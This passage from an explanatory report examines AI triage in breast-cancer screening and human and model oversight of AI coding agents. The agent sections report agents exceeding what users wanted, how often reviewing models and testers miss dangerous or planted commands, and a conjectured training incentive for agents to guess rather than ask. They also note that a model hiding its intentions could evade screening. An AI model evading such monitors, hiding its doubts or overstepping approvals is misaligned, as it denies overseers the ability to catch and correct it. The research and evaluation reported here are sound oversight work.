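| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Referral, lowest bar for clearing | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
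| Referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Referral, higher bar | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Referral, highest bar | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

At the main setting, the scheme missed 10.2% of cancers and wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, while one radiologist missed 12.8% and wrongly flagged 6.6%. The AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures, so the improvement came from letting it decide only the cases where its score was extreme.

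The safety net accounts for the rise in sensitivity. Clearing examinations unread can't find a cancer, and it misses any that a radiologist would have caught. At the lower threshold in the main setting, the AI cleared about 3% of the cancers in the tuning data. At that rate, it would have cleared about 84 of the 2,793 cancers in the test. When Leibig and colleagues combined the lowest bar for clearing with a safety net that intervened less often, sensitivity was 86.8%, no better than the radiologist's. Clearing does improve specificity, because radiologists can't raise false alarms about examinations they don't read.

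The main analysis covers only cancers found at screening. At least one of the two original radiologists had flagged each of them, so double reading automatically has a sensitivity of 100%, and the scheme could only be compared with a single reader. The single reader's measured sensitivity of 87.2% is also much higher than the true figure. If double reading finds about 70% of all cancers and one reader finds 87% of those, one reader finds about 61% of all cancers.

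Leaving out interval cancers could bias the result in either direction. Some would have been among the cleared examinations and counted as errors, while others might have triggered the safety net and counted as successes.

The simulation also replaced only one of the two readers. If the other radiologist still reads everything, every examination is seen. If both use the scheme, no radiologist reads that 63% of examinations, and Leibig and colleagues say that a study of this arrangement should include interval cancers. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the work.

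### The German programme in practice

Vara's system then went into use at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this study, known as PRAIM, for 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers had used it, and the other 201,079 were the control group.

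The AI tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. The safety net also worked differently than in the simulation. A radiologist first read the examination without help and saw a warning only if she called it normal and the AI's score was very high. Radiologists saw this warning 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

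After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled about the same share of women with AI (3.7%) as without it (3.8%). More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

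Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. This measured error rate for the AI's normal tags is probably too low for a scheme in which nobody reads those examinations, because it includes only cancers that a radiologist noticed. The interval cancers will become known only after two to three years of follow-up.

The tags may also have made radiologists less careful. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag or warning. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in their normal examinations, but they found 20. However, both groups sent about 5% of the examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference, which suggests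 that radiologists in the AI group were still looking for cancer. Chance may explain part of the difference, and so may radiologists' choice of software, since some read the normal examinations with the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the examinations tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual results. Recalls would have been 15% lower. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, about 1%, were in examinations tagged normal. To find those 20, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women, or 95 per cancer. Across the whole AI group, they found cancer in about one in seven women recalled.

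This calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, but cancer would be present in about 16 of every 1,000 examinations they read, up from six. The evidence on rare targets suggests that this would help them. They would also lose most of their practice with normal mammograms.

### Adding the cancers found between screenings

The German results lack data on interval cancers, which Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) provide in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. They ran a later version of Vara's AI on Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021, each already read by two radiologists. The records included 5,977 cancers found at screening and 1,812 interval cancers diagnosed within two years.

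The table shows how many of these cancers the AI would have cleared at four thresholds. The rates in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Share of examinations cleared | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | All cancers per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 1.7 |

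At the 70% threshold, counting interval cancers raises the error rate among the cleared examinations from 0.15 to 1.0 per 1,000. But the radiologists had also missed those 625 interval cancers, so leaving the cleared examinations unread would have added 107 missed cancers, raising the total from 1,812 to 1,919. Sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to about 75%, and the radiologists would have read 70% fewer examinations.

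The number of missed cancers rises steeply as the AI clears more examinations. The half of the examinations with the lowest scores contained 21 screen-detected cancers, or about one in 24,000 examinations. The tenth between the 80% and 90% thresholds contained 223, or about one in 460. A programme could therefore halve its reading and miss very few cancers, but it would miss many more if it raised the share cleared from 80% to 90%.

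Some of the 107 cases were clear, confident errors, since both radiologists had given 12 of them a score of at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Most were also potentially harmful, as 91 were invasive cancers, and about a sixth of those with a recorded grade had the most aggressive one.

A safety net could recover some of the loss. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores contained 147 interval cancers. Radiologists had already sent 51 of these to a consensus conference and cleared them, 21 after further tests. Even if the conference had recognised all 96 that only the AI had picked out, the gain would have fallen slightly short of the 107 lost. Flagging more examinations would bring in more cancers, but the conference could still clear some of them, as happened with the 51.

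Other studies show that measured error rates depend on follow-up. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of AI as an independent reader of mammograms. In one Spanish study of 15,987 examinations, the AI missed 13 cancers, all of them interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If the researchers had counted only cancers found at screening, they would have reported no missed cancers.

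The review also shows how the choice of denominator can make errors look negligible. In a Norwegian study of another AI system, only 957 of 122,969 examinations involved cancer, so a program that called every woman healthy would have been right more than 99% of the time. The AI missed cancer in 212 examinations, which is 0.17% of all examinations but 22% of those that involved cancer.

Danish researchers ran a similar simulation before introducing AI in the Copenhagen area. Vejborg (2026), who heads the region's programme, reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the simulation covered 114,421 examinations with two years of follow-up. The AI alone decided the lowest-scoring examinations, recalled the women with the very highest scores, and left the rest to two radiologists. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary double reading, and false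 alarms fell by a quarter. The counts in Zeng and colleagues' review imply that about 62% of examinations would have gone unread and that these unread examinations contained 105 cancers, or 1.5 per 1,000.

When the Danish researchers let the AI decide every case, with its sensitivity matched to the radiologists', false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. The AI was therefore useful for identifying examinations that were very likely normal, but a poor substitute for radiologists on the others.

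Some simulations understate the final error rate by assuming that radiologists find every cancer the AI sends them. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2024) simulated a Turkish programme in which the AI cleared the lowest-scoring mammograms and one radiologist read the rest. The AI cleared five of the 105 cancers, and the simulation counted the other 100 as found. In the real programme, two radiologists had found only 68.

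### Trials and live programmes

The strongest live evidence on missed cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. This difference could be due to chance, since the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Sensitivity was significantly higher statistically with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

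At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI decided whether one radiologist or two should read each examination. It also marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and the trial shows that a programme can save this much without a large rise in interval cancers. It can't show whether the low-scoring examinations needed a reader at all, or how much of the gain came from the marks.

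Copenhagen chose a similar arrangement for live use, although its simulation had been encouraging. From November 2021, one senior radiologist read each examination that the AI scored as low risk, and two read each of the others. By the end of 2022, 53,438 of 79,270 examinations (67%) had been scored as low risk. Single reading of this group led to 215 recalls and found 14 cancers, about one in 3,800 examinations. At one minute per examination, that is about 64 hours of reading for each cancer found.

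All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the two images, but the AI had no access to the earlier one, so its score could not reflect the difference. A stricter threshold would therefore have been an inefficient way to find these cancers. Giving the AI the earlier images would address the cause.

Vejborg reports that the programme's overall detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after it introduced AI, and recalls fell from 3.1% to 2.5%. These figures compare two periods, so other changes may have contributed. The published analysis of the detection rates, *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening*, followed women for at least 180 days, which is too short to count most interval cancers. In February 2026, Vejborg listed these cancers as the next thing to study.

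A Spanish trial came closest to a scheme in which people never see the accepted outputs. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes its results, which were published in March 2026. The researchers compared standard double reading with an AI-based method on the examinations of 31,301 women. In the AI-based method, the AI classed low-risk examinations, nearly two-thirds of the total, as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

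The AI strategy detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, and recalled 5.5% of women, compared with 4.8%. That amounts to about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls. The higher detection rate is a net figure. AI support could have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers in the examinations they read to hide a smaller number missed in the examinations they didn't. An organisation deciding whether to stop reading the low-risk group needs to know how many cancers it would miss, because it could keep the AI support and still read that group.

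Detection rates also omit any cancer that both strategies missed. The researchers recommended further safeguards before a programme leaves so many examinations unread. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes their call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

### Thresholds that don't travel

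The error rates above are specific to the AI version, threshold and programme that produced them. Vara updated its AI models three times during the German study, so the 20 cancers combine results from several versions. Copenhagen raised its threshold for low risk in May 2022, and its 14 cancers come from both thresholds.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI in the British health service. On past records from five screening services, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. Because of distribution shift, the new inputs differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

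The same study shows how much sensitivity depends on the length of follow-up. It counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening, which put the first reader's sensitivity at 43.7% and the AI's at 54.1%. In the German simulation, one radiologist's sensitivity was 87.2%, largely because the simulation counted only cancers found by screening. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up are not comparable, and an AI scheme's sensitivity is hard to interpret without that of human readers on the same women.

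### Comparing the schemes

The table gives the main results in the same terms. "Missed" is the share of known cancers the scheme did not detect, and "found" is the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women.

| Scheme | Examinations nobody read | How errors among the AI's normals came to light | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German simulation (Leibig and colleagues) | about 63%, if both readers use it | Original double reading | 10.2% missed | 12.8%, one radiologist |
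| Norwegian simulation, no safety net (Hovda and colleagues) | 70% | Original double reading and two years' follow-up | about 25% missed | about 23%, double reading |
| Danish simulation (Vejborg) | about 62% | Original double reading and two years' follow-up | 30.3% missed | 29.2%, double reading |
| German programme (Eisemann and colleagues) | none | Radiologists read them | 6.7 found | 5.7, double reading |
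| Danish programme (Vejborg) | none | One radiologist read them | 8.2 found | 7.0, double reading before AI |
| Swedish trial (Gommers and colleagues) | none | At least one radiologist, and two years' follow-up | 19.5% missed | 26.2%, double reading |
| Spanish trial (Allegretto) | nearly two-thirds | Standard double reading of the same women | 7.3 found | 6.3, double reading |

In the two simulations that count interval cancers, the scheme missed slightly more cancers than double reading did. All four live studies found more cancers with AI, but in each of them the AI also helped radiologists with the examinations they read. This suggests that the gains come from this help, and that leaving examinations unread when the AI classifies them as normal leads to a few more missed cancers, which the help may more than offset. A programme can use AI to help radiologists and still have them read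 every examination, so the argument for removing the reader is the time saved rather than the higher detection rate alone.

The schemes that did well also cleared only examinations with very low AI scores. The people who ran them could check the AI against double reading, and none relied on its scores as evidence that it was accurate.

There is no count of interval cancers from a live programme in which nobody reads the examinations the AI clears as normal. An ordinary randomised trial could hardly provide a precise one. If leaving 70% of examinations unread raised interval cancers by as little as the Norwegian figures suggest, from 1.78 to 1.89 per 1,000, a trial would need about 2.6 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 in each group. Having radiologists read the cleared examinations in parallel, as the Spanish researchers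 did, is far more efficient, because each cancer that only the radiologists find reveals an AI error.

These error rates can't be carried over to other kinds of work, where mistakes may be more common and harder to discover. Patients don't have chest X-rays on a fixed schedule, so if a hospital let an AI report the normal ones on its own, a tumour that the AI missed might come to light years later at a different hospital. If an AI moderated posts on a social network, people could appeal wrongful removals, but a harmful post that it approved might draw no complaint. A statistical office that let an AI categorise injury reports might hear of no errors at all, because nobody outside the office would see which category a report had received. In each case, a lack of reported errors would be weak evidence that the accepted outputs were right.

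## What changes when an AI agent decides when to ask?

An agent that decides when to ask for help can raise only the problems it notices. In a 2026 benchmark, leading models asked questions about 14% to 61% of the gaps in their instructions. Rules that force an agent to ask permission don't depend on its judgement, but people approve nearly every request. When Anthropic had dangerous commands slipped into the sessions of 1,053 testers, the testers caught 13.6% of the commands.

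### From single outputs to chains of steps

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose the accounts department gives an agent the whole job of paying suppliers. The agent searches the inbox, matches each invoice to an order, updates bank details that have changed, schedules the payments and writes a summary for the clerk.

Each step depends on earlier ones. If the agent matches an invoice to the wrong supplier, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still pay the wrong company. It may also have no clear point to stop, because each step looks reasonable given the last. The clerk then uses the agent's summary to decide whether to approve the payments, and the summary won't mention a mismatch that the agent didn't detect.

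Even a small error rate also adds up over many steps. If each step has probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is 90% for ten steps but only 37% for 100. Suppose the agent asks for review of 60% of its wrong steps and a person corrects them all. The error rate falls to 0.4% per step, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to 67%.

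Real errors aren't independent. One misunderstanding can cause errors in twenty consecutive steps, so for the same average error rate, more runs may be error-free than the formula predicts. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. The calculation therefore shows roughly how quickly risk can grow, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

### Agents that ask when unsure

The simplest arrangement lets the agent decide when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 software and database tasks. They removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in most tasks. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied a missing item only if the agent asked about it.

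The table shows the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all information supplied | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

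On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The drop is large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 14% of the time. The researchers also kept only tasks that models nearly always failed without asking, so the results don't show how often agents fail at ordinary work because they didn't ask a question.

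Requiring the agent to ask all its questions at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because most gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

An agent is even less likely to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context) on 48 tasks, with 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was vague or missing, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points. When the restrictions were vague or missing, completion fell by only two points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended restrictions fell by 73 points.

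Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete some of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. They also found that how often agents asked varied more between harnesses (the software around a model) than between models, so an organisation may be able to get more questions from the same model by changing its harness.

Agents ask for help in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice of approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Claude itself classified the sessions. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be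 stopping at the right moments, and these counts don't measure whether it is.

### Rules that require approval

Under fixed rules, the agent doesn't decide when to ask. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked permission before running most commands or changing files. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default asks before acting outside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Unlike a confidence threshold, such a rule can stop an agent that is confidently wrong, but it also makes the agent ask about many harmless actions.

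Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about plans. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

The experiment with 1,053 testers is more direct evidence. A research company hired them for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. People who approve quickly see more prompts, which could explain part of this drop. The testers also had no projects of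 their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Still, the dangerous command was rare, and people tend to miss rare targets.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with those checks switched off. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had let Codex run any command that begins with "python", which allows it to do almost anything.

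### A second model as the reviewer

Both companies now offer a second model that screens the agent's actions in place of the user. OpenAI's documentation describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no extra permissions. Fixed rules still decide which actions need screening. Claude Code, for example, can read files and edit them within the project without screening.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person would therefore see three requests instead of 720, each already refused by the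 reviewing model. Nobody would see the 713 approvals, which correspond to accepted outputs in confidence-based review.

How many dangerous actions the screening misses depends on the test:

| Developer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
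| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It is imprecise because it is based on only about nine misses, but it is the only figure in the table that reflects what an agent did in real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

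Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the screening model so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the screening model catch less real overreach. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict corrected fewer of its errors.

The experiment with testers also shows that adding human approval to the screening model would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The model let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. They caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the model blocked, so the ones it missed were harder for people to catch too.

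Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users chose between the two modes themselves, and a model graded the harm.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that screening is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely defeated planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that screening is unreliable against a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or act within the sandbox.

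### Can agents predict their own success?

An agent that could tell when it was failing could ask for help in time. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success at several points. It saw the agent's steps so far during the work and the finished code afterwards.

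| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The model's confidence fell during the work, but by almost the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. A rule that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted good and bad attempts alike. Confidence was higher again when the model saw only the finished code, probably because the code looked plausible. On one task, the model correctly named the main risk before starting and estimated a 45% chance of success. After reading the finished code, which didn't work, it raised the estimate to 82%.

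Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, against 0.51 to 0.58), though the differences could be due to chance. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs made it less overconfident. The share of failed attempts that it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

Training can improve these predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating, at every step, an accurate probability that the whole task would succeed. On recorded attempts at two text games and a simulated shopping task, the model's AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Much of that gain may reflect how long the attempt had run. A formula that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained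 model on both games.

In live tests, the trained agent's confidence at its first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but its confidence was much less useful for distinguishing failing from successful attempts at the same task. If larger agents behave the same way, their confidence would be more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person at the start than for deciding when to stop partway through.

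### Testing the agent and the reviewer together

READY, a framework published by Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI in September 2026, evaluates an agent together with the people who review its work. An organisation first defines success for its own task, which can include following the right procedure as well as reaching the right answer. It then sets a target for reliability, the share of cases that end in success after any review. An oversight policy determines when a person steps in, and Chatrath and colleagues look for the cheapest policy that meets the target.

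If review happens only at the end, the expected cost of a case is

cost = cost of running the agent + share reviewed × cost of a review

In the clinical audits described earlier, about 83.8% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts accepted without review were right. Reviewers handled the other 29.6% of cases. Assuming they succeeded 90% of the time, overall reliability would be 0.704 × 83.8% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%. If a run cost £1 and a review £20, each audit would cost £6.92 on average, compared with £8.84 for GPT-5.4, which needed review in 39.2% of cases.

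READY also reports how often reviewers must succeed for the policy to pass. At the 76% target, they had to succeed on 67.7% of deferred cases with Sonnet 5, 80.5% with GPT-5.4 and 89.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. An organisation can compare these requirements with its reviewers' measured accuracy. Even 67.7% may be demanding, since the fact-checkers' majority vote was right on only 71.3% of their queue.

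The result holds only if future cases resemble the test cases and the agent and its tools stay the same. The audits also did not test the hardest feature of agents, which is that a person's answer partway through a run changes the agent's later steps. The researchers applied the policy only after the agent had finished, so they could replay the same runs with different thresholds. If the agent could ask questions during a run, each policy would need its own runs. READY allows for such questions in principle, but Chatrath and colleagues leave testing them to future work.

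### Does agent design weaken oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents erode the abilities people need to oversee them. The user must pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. After repeated requests, she learns to approve without looking. She also loses practice, the problem Bainbridge described in plant operators.

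The last step in their argument is that developers who treat approvals as a sign of good work during training may reward agents for whatever a tired person approves, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Each generation of agents could then be harder to oversee than the last. This feedback loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of it. They support the earlier steps with research into older kinds of automation, some studies of AI use, and users' own reports.

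*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked its work less after it had repeatedly done well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others had deliberately stopped checking work that didn't matter much, which may be a sensible use of their time. Some didn't notice that they had stopped paying attention until the AI made an obvious mistake.

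The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants easily found defects that caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only general tests that couldn't have revealed it. The study shows that people can feel attentive while missing errors, but it can't show whether months of working with agents had made participants worse at finding errors.

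A common reply is that approving every action isn't effective oversight either. Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. In its usage data, experienced users appear to work this way. They let Claude Code run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupt it in 9% of turns, compared with 5%. But more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

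Mitchell and colleagues want agents to ask only about decisions that need human judgement and to present related changes together. They also want organisations to check whether reviewers notice planted errors. They expect better explanations to help only partly, because tired users don't read them closely. They reject the idea that users will adapt as they did to search engines, because following an agent through many steps is harder than judging a search result. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a person who has stopped following the details can still recognise when to step in. No long-term study has tested this on people who supervise agents.

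### The incentive to ask too rarely

An agent may also fail to ask because its training rewarded it for finishing without interruption. Trębacz and colleagues write that a model optimised to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. Trinh and colleagues write that most agent benchmarks score a lucky guess the same as an answer the agent checked with the user. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive to guess on factual questions.

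Agents have a stronger incentive to guess instead of asking when users miss mistakes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a result the user accepts and 0 for one she rejects, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. If asking always leads to a correct result, the agent earns 0.9 by asking. If it guesses, it has a 70% chance of being right. When the user catches every mistake, guessing earns 0.7 on average, so the agent should ask. When she catches only one mistake in ten, guessing earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so training would favour guessing.

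No published experiment has shown that deployed agents hide their doubts for this reason. The low rate of questions in HiL-Bench has at least two possible causes. In some failures, the agent held a wrong belief and never noticed the gap. In others, it expressed considerable uncertainty and still made the error. Only the second kind of failure is consistent with an agent that has learned not to ask, but it could equally come from an agent that doesn't know how to act on its doubts.

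Developers can change the reward, but its exact values affect when the agent asks. *PACT* (2026), a system for robots that assist people, gives 1 point for correctly not asking, 1 − *c* for a necessary question, −*c* for an unnecessary one and −1 for failing to ask a necessary one, where *c* is the penalty for asking. If a question is needed with probability *p*, asking earns *p* − *c* on average and not asking earns 1 − 2*p*. Asking is better only when *p* is above (1 + *c*)/3, or about 37% when *c* is 0.1. A robot trained on this reward should therefore learn to stay silent when there is a 30% chance that it needs to ask. That might be acceptable when it lays a table but not when it handles medicine.

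An agent can also weigh the expected benefit of each question against the burden of asking it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an agent that did this satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many. The agent also scored about six points higher than one that always asked.

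Training can also improve an agent's judgement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. But the models in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) still asked too few questions after training. When they chose how many to ask, they generally stopped sooner than when the researchers set the number, and didn't find some of the missing information.

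## How can errors that nobody reviewed be found and counted?

An organisation can estimate how many errors pass unseen by having people check a random sample of the accepted outputs. Checking the review queue can't provide this estimate, however many of its items people check. In the fact-checking experiment, an estimate accurate to within two percentage points would take about 480 random checks, more than the 280 sentences in the queue. Targeted searches usually find more errors per check than random sampling does.

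### What the review queue can't reveal

In the first invoice example, the document reader misread 100 of 1,000 invoices and sent 200 to the clerks.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review queue | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Accepted outputs | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Even if the clerks never make a mistake, their work fills in only the first row. The second row could contain anywhere from 0 to 800 errors without changing anything the clerks see. Suppose suppliers complain about four of the 40 wrong payments. The department's records then show 64 errors, 60 of them from the queue, so a manager might conclude that 94% of errors reach a clerk when the true figure is 60%.

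Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. The first test's sensitivity then comes out too high and its specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

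*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the usual correction, the Begg and Greenes method, which assumes that untested patients have the disease as often as tested patients with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cases among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The scan's sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%.

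The corrected figure is still doubtful. Doctors may have chosen those 40 patients because they had other symptoms, in which case the disease is rarer among the other 360. The correction also depends on just five cases. The 95% interval for 5 out of 40 runs from about 4% to 27%, which puts the sensitivity anywhere between 38% and 80%. Choosing patients at random would remove the selection bias, and choosing more than 40 would narrow the interval.

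### How large an audit sample needs to be

An audit sample is a random selection of accepted outputs for people to check. If people check *n* outputs and find *k* errors, the estimated error rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, about 125 of the 1,638 accepted verdicts were wrong, or 7.63%. For a margin of two points, the sample size would have to be

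*n* = 1.96² × 0.0763 × 0.9237 / 0.02² ≈ 680

That formula assumes an endless supply of outputs. When the sample is a large part of a fixed batch, fewer checks are enough, because less of the batch remains unchecked. The finite-population correction divides *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the size of the batch. Here it reduces 680 checks to about 480, which is enough only to estimate the error rate in this batch. Predicting the rate in later batches still takes about 680.

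The table shows what other sample sizes would achieve for the same 1,638 verdicts.

| Checks | Errors found, on average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | ±5.0 points |
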